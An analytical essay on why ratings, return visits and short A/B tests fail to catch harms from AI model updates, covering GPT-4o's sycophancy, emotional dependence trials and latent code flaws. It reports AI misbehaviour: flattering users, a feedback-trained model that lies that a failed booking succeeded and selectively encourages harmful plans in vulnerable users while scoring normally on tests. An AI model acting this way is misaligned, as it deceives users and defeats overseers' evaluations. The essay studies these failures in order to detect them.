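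OpenAI's later figures also suggest that the fault persisted. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company withdrew the new version and adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service, but changing a prompt has less effect than further training. On an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. When OpenAI graded a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users, so GPT-4o was sycophantic about three to four times as often.

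This A/B test could reveal the fault because OpenAI measured sycophancy directly instead of relying on what users liked. But the results are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say exactly which GPT-4o version it used or how often either model was sycophantic in absolute terms. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, which could make the offline result look better than the model's behavior in ordinary use. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a comparable figure for HH, so outsiders can't tell how much worse it was than GG.

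An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), supports this. A model played the user in 20-turn conversations that began with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, or pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5 in 14 conversations with each, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and encouragement of delusions.

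The two graders agreed only moderately, and the GPT-4o in the audit may not have been the exact version that OpenAI restored in April 2025. Kirgis and colleagues also ran the same conversations through the API, which most researchers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour there as in ChatGPT, although OpenAI offers the API version as a match for the one in ChatGPT. An outsider who tested only the API would have overestimated the harmful behaviour of the version most people used.

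### Did the process work?

In the podcast, OpenAI's leaders defended the company's handling of the episode. Chen said OpenAI caught the problem fairly early and took it suitably seriously, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said he was proud of how the company had acted. They compared model updates to changes in ordinary software, which developers make often and roll back when they don't work. On that view, developers can't foresee every problem and can find some only through real use.

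OpenAI responded quickly compared with other cases. It reduced the problem with a new prompt about two days after completing the rollout and removed the faulty model within two more days. Anthropic took six weeks to clear the last of its misrouted requests in 2025. OpenAI also published a detailed explanation within a week, in which it admitted that it had overruled its testers.

But the staged part of the release did not produce that result. The A/B test was the only stage that limited exposure while gathering evidence from users, and it gave OpenAI a reason to go ahead. The problem became clear only after everyone had the update, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. A middle stage might have caught it sooner. If one user in 100,000 complained publicly, a release to 1% of weekly users would have produced about 50 complaints and a release to 10% about 500, which might have been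 enough to reveal a pattern. Whoever read them at OpenAI would still have needed the authority to act on complaints while the metrics looked good.

OpenAI withdrew HH quickly partly because its fault was ridiculous enough to spread on social media. GG attracted less public mockery and stayed in service. If GG was the restored version, the default model remained too sycophantic for more than four months, compared with about four days for HH. That period ran from late March until GPT-5 replaced the model in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries link the longer period to serious harm among some heavy users, which a later section covers.

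To its credit, OpenAI quickly rolled back the worst version, but its live test had failed to catch the sycophancy, and a model that flattered users more subtly could have passed the same test without causing an outcry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid being sycophantic when people would notice. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agreed that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but questioned what the tests would have shown and whether the restored ChatGPT was really fixed.

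## Why ratings and return visits can rise when a model gets worse

In April 2025, OpenAI treated users' preference for a flattering version of GPT-4o as evidence of quality. People rate an answer partly for how much it helps them and partly for how it feels to read, and an update can improve one while worsening the other.

### A metric with two ingredients

A simple formula describes the problem:

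ΔM = a·ΔU + b·ΔP.

Here ΔM is the change in a live metric, such as the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-up. ΔU is the change in usefulness, the share of answers that serve the user well, and ΔP is the change in pleasantness, the share that users find pleasant. The metric moves a points for each point of change in usefulness and b points for each point of change in pleasantness. The weight a is usually below 1 because users can only mark down the faults they notice.

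Suppose an update lowers the share of useful answers from 80% to 77% and raises the share of pleasant ones by five points. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, the metric changes by −1.2 + 1.5 = +0.3 points. With these weights, the metric rises despite the loss of usefulness whenever the share of pleasant answers grows by more than four points.

Collecting more data doesn't help here, though engineers usually do so when they see a small, doubtful gain. The table assumes that the true thumbs-up share rises from 80% to 80.3% and that the developer tests at the usual 5% significance level.

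| Ratings per version | Chance of a significant improvement | Chance of a significant decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | practically none |

With a thousand ratings, the developer would most likely see no difference and might look more closely, but with a million, they would almost certainly conclude that the worse model is better. The metric doesn't measure what the developer cares about, which statisticians call a failure of validity. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct this problem. If competent graders checked 2,900 answers from each version, they would detect the fall in usefulness four times in five, by the sample-size formula used earlier.

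If engineers repaired the fault, usefulness would rise by three points, pleasantness would fall by five, and the metric would drop by 0.3. A developer who followed the metric would therefore release the faulty update and reject the repair.

### How much people prefer agreement

The example works only if people reward agreement strongly enough to outweigh a loss of quality. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured this preference.

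The researchers first checked how often 11 leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

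Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested the effect on users. In two of them, people imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that the researchers had set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. The table shows how the answers of people who had the agreeable model differed from those of the other group.

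| What participants rated after the live chat, on a seven-point scale | Difference with the agreeable model |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

Ratings and return visits in a live test roughly correspond to the experiments' measures of quality and likelihood of using the model again. Server logs don't record whether a user apologised to a friend. In the experiments with imagined quarrels, agreeable replies had larger effects on people's sense of being right and their willingness to make amends than on those two measures.

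Even an A/B test with about 170 people per group would usually find that the agreeable model scored higher on quality and likelihood of return, judging by the width of the study's confidence intervals. Two successive versions of a real product would differ much less than these two models did, so detecting a preference between them would take a larger test, but a canary at a big service includes far more than 170 people.

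When the researchers varied the style of the replies, a friendly, human-like tone did not significantly change how people judged the quarrel, how they rated the reply's quality or whether they wanted to use the model again. Pleasantness in the formula may therefore depend more on being told one is right than on compliments, and a model updated to drop the compliments but keep agreeing might earn nearly the same ratings. Written comments might not expose the problem either, because participants often called the agreeable models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

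Participants in the study said whether they would return, but the researchers did not observe whether they did. The study compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The case for harm is stronger in the experiments based on the forum's verdicts, although Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts reflect the norms of one community.

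### What people rated highly in real conversations with Claude

Data from real use support this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they could leave a person less in control of their own life. The researchers looked for Claude confirming a false belief, making a moral judgement on the user's behalf, or taking over a personal decision or action, for example by writing every message in a romance. The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

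The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

When the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. If users had let Claude make a judgement or write a message for them and it had gone badly, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Some of these users returned to the chat to write things like "I regretted it instantly". But if users had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average, presumably because most of them still held it. So users gave lower ratings once they recognised the harm, which may be after a canary window has closed.

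This evidence is observational. Each rating covered a whole conversation rather than one answer, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more independent-minded reply. People who ask for personal advice might give higher ratings in general, though Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subjects.

They also tested whether a preference model shares the bias. Developers train a preference model on comparisons between answers, then use it to score a language model's output during training. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and let the preference model choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means the preference model did little to discourage the behaviour.

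### Who gives ratings

Thumbs data comes only from people who choose to rate an answer. Sharma and colleagues caution that their rated conversations differ from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problems. The mix of rated conversations can also change. As models improve, people have fewer plain failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. Like the rising standards of raters described earlier, this shift makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable.

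Self-selection can bias even a simultaneous comparison. Suppose 5% of the people who are delighted by an answer or notice an error in it rate it, and nobody else does. The table shows what happens if a new version makes both groups larger.

| For every 100,000 answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that delight the user | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Answers with an error the user notices | 10,000 | 11,000 |
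| Thumbs-up | 500 | 750 |
| Thumbs-down | 500 | 550 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 50% | 58% |

Errors have become 10% more common, but the approval rate has risen by eight points. A developer who counted thumbs-down per 100,000 answers, instead of combining both kinds of rating into one percentage, would see the increase in errors. Detecting it reliably takes more data, since a difference of 50 thumbs-down is within ordinary chance variation. With a million answers per version, the difference would be about five standard deviations.

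### What happens when developers train on ratings

Developers also train models on ratings, which can widen the gap between approval and usefulness. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly collected these ratings and trained the model to produce more of what the simulated users approved and less of what they rejected.

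Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Users rated it highly because they didn't know they had no ticket. In the formula, the weight on usefulness was close to zero for this fault.

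In another setting, modelled on therapy, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other 98% suitable advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

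Computing the metric separately for the affected group helps with diluted faults but fails here. A developer who isolated the 2% would find that their ratings had gone up, because those users approved of the harmful answers. The developer would need someone to read the conversations and judge the answers.

Williams and colleagues used another model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, but this only partly helped. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but learned to talk people out of booking, which a filter for lies would probably miss. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

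The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a commercial product, because all the users were simulated, the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm, and some of the settings were deliberately artificial. The same problems did appear in a second family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment is most useful for showing that a model can become much worse for a small group while the average rating rises and the usual safety scores stay flat.

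### When a less flattering model looks like a regression

The formula predicts that people will sometimes complain about an improvement. GPT-5 may be an example. OpenAI measured it as far less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but its launch in August 2025 angered many users. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33% after the GPT-5 launch. For Replika, the share rose from 13% to 38% after the app abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023.

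Some people described the change as losing somebody, writing that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health. The researchers counted words and did not diagnose anyone. De Freitas also notes that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average.

Users were angry about more than the loss of flattery. OpenAI also removed access to older models when it launched GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose working routines had broken and others who suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 13-point rise came from these complaints, the loss of GPT-4o's warmth, or any real faults in GPT-5. Some of the anger may also have been a dislike of sudden change,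 which often fades, but OpenAI didn't wait to see whether it would. Within days of the launch, Altman said the company would bring GPT-4o back.

A canary of GPT-5 could have produced the same reaction on a smaller scale. Ratings would have fallen, and without a direct measure of sycophancy, engineers could not have told whether the model was worse or was better but less liked.

The update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026 is a counterexample, because it made the model both less flattering and less accurate. OpenAI changed the model, which free ChatGPT users receive, to give shorter answers with less ingratiating language. According to Infobae's summary of the safety addendum that OpenAI published with the update, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed those error rates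 only in a chart, but it published figures for its health tests, in which a higher score is better.

| Measure | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for answer length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

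All five scores fell, though modestly. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new MentalHealthBench score. If the old score was equally uncertain, the three-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to be significant on its own. Shorter answers leave out more, but the main HealthBench score already adjusts for length, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain that drop.

After an update like this one, complaints about the cooler tone and about accuracy are likely to arrive together, and thumbs-down ratings don't separate them. A developer who expected complaints about tone might have dismissed those about accuracy as more of the same. OpenAI could see the loss of accuracy because it ran offline tests with answers that graders could check. Infobae also cites the news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's announcement included no comparative results for the reduction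 in flattery, so outsiders can see part of what the update made worse but not how much flattery it removed.

### When ratings and return visits are reliable

The metrics are still useful. A thumbs-down often marks a real error, and the Claude users who wrote that they regretted sending a message had good reason to give low ratings. Developers also test models on such reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report on the 7 October version, covers how the models perform in cases that users had flagged.

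Ratings work best when the user can check the answer quickly. A programmer who runs code knows within seconds whether it works, and a person who asks for a summary of their own letter can spot a mistake. Few people can check a medical explanation, and someone who asks whether they were right to quit a job may never learn the answer. The weights in the formula therefore depend on the task. The update in the first example makes answers three points less useful and five points more pleasant. The table applies that update to two kinds of request, using invented weights.

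| Request | Weight on usefulness | Weight on pleasantness | Change in thumbs-up share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code the user runs at once | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.2 points |
| Advice on a personal conflict | 0.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 points |

If fewer than about 44% of the ratings come from coding, the overall average rises and the update looks like an improvement. A developer who separated coding requests from personal ones would see that programmers' ratings fell and could investigate. Separating them helps only if the fault affects both kinds of request. If an update made the model too agreeable about personal matters but left its code unchanged, the developer would get no warning.

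Even for tasks that users can check, a thumbs-down is better evidence that an answer is bad than the absence of one is that it is good. Users give a thumbs-down to some correct answers, such as an accurate but unwelcome reply about a business plan. A developer can find these by reading a sample of the answers rated thumbs-down, which is much easier than finding the bad answers that users liked.

Return visits are also a good sign when people have alternatives, can see the results of their work and come back with a new task each time. An accountant who keeps using an assistant to reconcile invoices would probably leave if it made expensive mistakes. But a worse model can also bring people back more often. If a bug takes four attempts to fix instead of two, the user sends twice as many messages, and a metric based on messages or session length will rise. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues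 gives another reason for caution, since the people who most wanted to use the model again were those it had told they were right.

A more basic defence of these metrics is that pleasantness has value in itself. People may reasonably prefer a kind answer to a curt one, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings they found could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. On this view, a developer who ignores a fall in ratings on the grounds that users merely miss the warmth is overruling them without good reason.

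That is a fair objection to dismissing complaints, but higher ratings still don't show that a model is better. People who enjoy being agreed with haven't necessarily chosen to receive wrong answers, and they usually don't know the answers are wrong. The objection is stronger when someone understands the trade-off and still prefers the warmer model. Ratings and return visits collected over a few days can't distinguish these cases, or show whether people come back because the model is useful or because they are beginning to depend on it.

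## Emotional dependence, which builds over weeks or months

A user can rate a flattering answer within a minute, but emotional dependence takes many conversations to develop. Emotionally dependent users rely on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that displaces other relationships or harms them. On Google's tenfold schedule, the first users have had a new version for only three days when everyone else receives it, so someone who talks to it once a day would have had three conversations. Researchers who followed people for several weeks found that reactions to a chatbot change a good deal after that.

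### How attachment changes with repeated use

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to comparing two versions of a product. The researchers made five versions of an open model from Meta by altering its internal activity to make it more or less inclined to build a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked and claimed feelings of its own, and the coldest was formal. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

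In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only four points, because people had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. Average helpfulness ratings were almost the same for both throughout.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. These ratings were six points higher with the warm versions. They rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

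The researchers also sorted participants by how their liking for the model and their distress about stopping changed over the month. About 23% became sadder about stopping while liking the model less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. A developer couldn't have classified participants this way after three days, because the pattern is a trend across weekly surveys. The engagement ratings would have been ready by then, and they favoured the warm versions most strongly at the start.

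People became most attached to a moderately warm version, halfway between the unaltered model and the warmest one, which put some off. Kirk and colleagues placed 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 was a little over a quarter of the way from the unaltered model to the warmest. An update that made such a model slightly friendlier would therefore move it towards the point of greatest attachment.

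To test whether a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations deepens attachment, Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their past chats. People noticed the difference, but it had little effect on attachment and no detectable effect on wellbeing. Over four weeks, repeated contact seems to matter more than what the model remembers. Nobody has run a similar experiment lasting years, though some people will keep one assistant that long.

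### Why the early signs look like success

People who are becoming dependent on a chatbot tend to open it more often and stay longer, and both changes register as improvements in engagement metrics. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of companion chatbot users, a score for compulsive or harmful use had a correlation of 0.30 with session length and 0.34 with session frequency. Loneliness had a correlation of only 0.10 with session length and no significant correlation with frequency.

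If an update led 1% of a service's weekly users to go from three days of use a week to seven, and everyone else stayed at three, the average number of daily users would rise by about 1.3%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. In this hypothetical example, dependence in 1% of users would account for about a quarter of the growth OpenAI wanted.

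OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Returning probably does show that for most people. The correlation between frequency of use and problematic use is 0.34, so frequency accounts for only about 11% of the variation in problematic use, and a developer who treated every rise in visits as harm would usually be wrong. To detect dependence, the developer has to ask people about it or look for it in their conversations.

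Some warnings of emotional dependence come early. In May 2024, outside testers tried a more humanlike ChatGPT voice that paused and sighed, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional wellbeing.

### Trials of using a chatbot at all

That study included a trial with the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires covered loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The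 researchers took their starting measure of dependence after a week, since people had to use the chatbot before they could depend on it. By then, an update released on Google's schedule would have been live for everyone for several days.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and they socialised less. But the researchers did not assign people to heavier or lighter use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. With time of use held constant, people who had the expressive voice scored about a tenth of a point lower on the five-point dependence scale than those who typed. Loneliness fell slightly over the month across the whole sample, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out an effect of the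 season or the holidays.

A Stanford-led team reversed the design and paid existing users to stop (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and other practical tasks. Half agreed to give up AI assistants for 14 days and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

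Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Based on the reported p-value, the plausible range is about 0.01 to 0.19. People in that group also saw more people in person, and some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

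These results call for caution. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and trials too small for the effect they find tend to overstate it. About 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Participants also knew how long they had given up AI, which could have affected their answers. The effect may have lasted partly because the two-week group kept using AI less. They reported lower use at the follow-up, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference from the other group. On the other hand, the trial admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent.

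Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the fall did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. If habits formed over many months cause the effect, they formed under many successive versions of the model. Both groups in a short A/B test would already have those habits, so comparing the groups would not show the habits' effect.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest study here, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. The study was not an experiment, and people whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may have turned to the chatbots more. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out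 by the second survey.

To decide whether to ship an update, a release team needs to know whether the new version does more harm than the one it would replace, and it can't learn that from any of these results. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it, across whatever models people had between May and July 2026. Every version of an assistant could increase loneliness a little, and the newest could still be the least harmful.

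### What a comparison between two versions needs

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a trial closer to that question in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They used instructions and an extra editing step to turn one fixed version of GPT-4o into a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, much as a developer might change a system prompt. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 sessions discussing personal problems with one of the three or were given no chatbot.

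At the end, people using the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their inclination to turn to friends and family and to the model was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller than with the neutral version. People using the sycophantic version were also 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their real social interactions, though they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers found no difference in mood between the two groups.

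The shift towards asking the chatbot appeared early and lasted all three weeks, which suggests that a one-week survey could catch part of the effect. But the feeling of being understood by the chatbot kept growing, even though the program erased each conversation before the next. Ratings would not have revealed a problem at any stage, because people found the sycophantic version more helpful and felt better after using it. In a separate test where 500 people tried all three versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

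Such a comparison needs about 16/d² people in each group to finish the trial, according to the earlier sample-size formula, where d is the difference between the two versions in standard deviations. Asking the same questions at the start as well reduces this number considerably, because most of the variation between people exists before the trial begins. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers at the start and at the end, which cuts the sample by 64%.

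| Difference between versions, in standard deviations | Trial result of about this size | People per group, survey at the end only | People per group, surveys at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Sycophantic against neutral chatbot, social satisfaction (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 400 | 140 |
| 0.10 | Two weeks without AI, loneliness (Zhao and colleagues) | 1,600 | 580 |
| 0.05 | Limit of the plausible range for warm against cold versions, emotional health (Kirk and colleagues) | 6,400 | 2,300 |
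| 0.02 | None | 40,000 | 14,400 |

Successive versions of a real product usually differ much less than a chatbot told to agree and one with agreement removed, so the lower rows are the realistic ones. Even those numbers are small for a large service. If only 2% of the people invited answered both surveys, a developer would need to invite about 115,000 people per group, or about one in 9,000 of a billion weekly users, to detect a difference of 0.05.

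Running a test for longer is harder than adding people to it. Suppose the difference between two versions grows steadily and reaches 0.05 standard deviations after four weeks. After four days it is about 0.007, and detecting it takes 49 times as many people, or about 113,000 per group instead of 2,300. A very large service could collect that many answers, but such a small difference could easily arise because one version's users were slightly more willing to fill in a survey. If the harm appears only in the fourth week, as most of the rise in separation distress did, four days of data won't show it, however many people take part.

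Harm confined to a few users is even harder to detect because averaging dilutes it. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reports that, in a companion study, OpenAI found frequent emotional conversations in only a small group of heavy voice users. If an update made 1% of users worse off by half a standard deviation, the average would move by 0.005 standard deviations, and even with two surveys each group would need about 230,000 people. Counting people who show signs of dependence works better when the signs are clear enough. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found one extra case for every 23 people, a rise of about four percentage points, which takes roughly 1,500 people per group to detect. Detecting a rise a quarter that size would take 24,000 people per group.

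Both groups would also have to stay on fixed versions throughout. OpenAI changed ChatGPT about every eight days in early 2026, so a four-week trial started then would have spanned three or four updates. A later section covers the drawbacks of keeping some people on an old version for that long (a holdback).

### Doubts about the evidence

Some researchers think that claims of dependence go beyond the evidence. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) argues that calling heavy use an addiction requires convincing evidence of impaired control, distress and harm to everyday functioning, which research on chatbots had not provided. The paper warns that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official clinical diagnosis.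 In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated only six of 22 empirical studies as at least moderately strong evidence. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so the count depends on one person's judgement.

Emotional dependence is also hard to measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that many dependence scales adapt questions about craving and withdrawal from research on other technologies, which may mix emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. If an update made a model much better at programming, people would miss it more when it was unavailable, and a release team using such a scale could mistake the improvement for harm.

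Some results favour chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week were less lonely after each session than before it, by 0.20 standard deviations. Their loneliness after the session was also significantly lower than the control group's on four of the seven days, although it fell over the week in both groups. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month, with no detectable benefit at the end. Both findings could be right, since the first concerns relief around the time of use and the second concerns what remains after weeks, and a canary window would mainly record the relief.

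Together, the trials suggest that a few weeks with a warmer or more agreeable chatbot can increase attachment to it and slightly change how people feel about the company of others, with no measurable effect on the average person's mental health. The trials don't rule out serious harm to a few people, because averages over one or two thousand participants would probably not show it.

### Cases that came to light later

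The reports of serious harm mostly concern GPT-4o in 2025, and they became public slowly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. The table gives the time elapsed since the GG update of late March 2025. The figures for October 2026 come from a Wall Street Journal report as summarised by Digital Trends.

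| Date | What became public | Time since the GG update |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI | About 5 months |
| October 2025 | OpenAI published its estimates of how many users show signs of crisis or heightened attachment | About 7 months |
| November 2025 | The New York Times had found nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations, with nine people hospitalised and three dead; OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits | About 8 months |
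| October 2026 | The Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and counted at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o | Over 18 months |

These reports don't show that the chatbot caused the deaths or crises. People already in distress may be more likely to spend hours talking to a chatbot, and reporters and lawyers learn of the cases that families bring forward. Digital Trends adds that other AI models were implicated in some of the incidents. The totals grew partly because investigation continued, so the growth doesn't show that harm was still increasing.

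Even if the chatbot contributed, the cases are hard to attribute to one update. Raine signed up in 2024 and began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, so his conversations probably took place under more than one version. The Times describes other people who used the chatbot for many hours every day, with effects that lasted weeks or months. No A/B test tracked those people from one update to the next.

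Some of the harm seems to build within a single long conversation, which makes it easier to test for. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges. According to Digital Trends, the company now reports that newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. A developer can run such a simulation before release in far less time than an attachment takes to form, but it can't show whether a person will gradually stop calling their friends.

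Late discovery also makes a rollback more painful, because people who have barely used an update after three days may rely on it after several months. Harvard Gazette reports that among Reddit posts expressing attachment-related loss after Replika's 2023 update, about 20% also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas, who led that research, thinks the main risk of attachment is the power it gives the company, whose decisions can then hurt the user. A developer who discovers dependence late has to weigh the harm of leaving the model in service against the distress of withdrawing it.

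## Flaws in generated code that surface long after release

A latent code flaw is a defect or vulnerability in generated code that passes its first checks and comes to light later. Emotional dependence grows with use, so most of it develops after a canary window closes, whereas a latent code flaw can exist from the first day and stay hidden for years. If an update makes a model write more of these flaws, the canary group's programs already contain them during the window, but nobody has found them yet.

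### One flaw from request to discovery

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a feature that unpacks the zip files customers upload. An attacker can name a file in an archive so that it lands in another folder, where it might overwrite part of the program. Safe code checks the file names. The agent's code doesn't, but it unpacks every ordinary archive correctly. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mentions a flaw of this kind as one that a functional test can't catch. The table follows the flaw through a project, with invented dates.

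| Day | Event | What live metrics record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes the code, and it compiles | A completed request |
| 1 | The project's tests unpack ordinary archives | Passing tests |
| 1 | The programmer keeps the code | An accepted suggestion |
| 2 | A colleague approves the change and merges it into the main program | A merged change |
| 3 | Customers start using the feature | No errors |
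| 400 | A security researcher reports the flaw | Nothing that points to the model |

Safe code would have produced the same entries for the first three days. If the new model version wrote code faster by leaving out such checks, an A/B test would favour it.

### How many flaws come to light during the window

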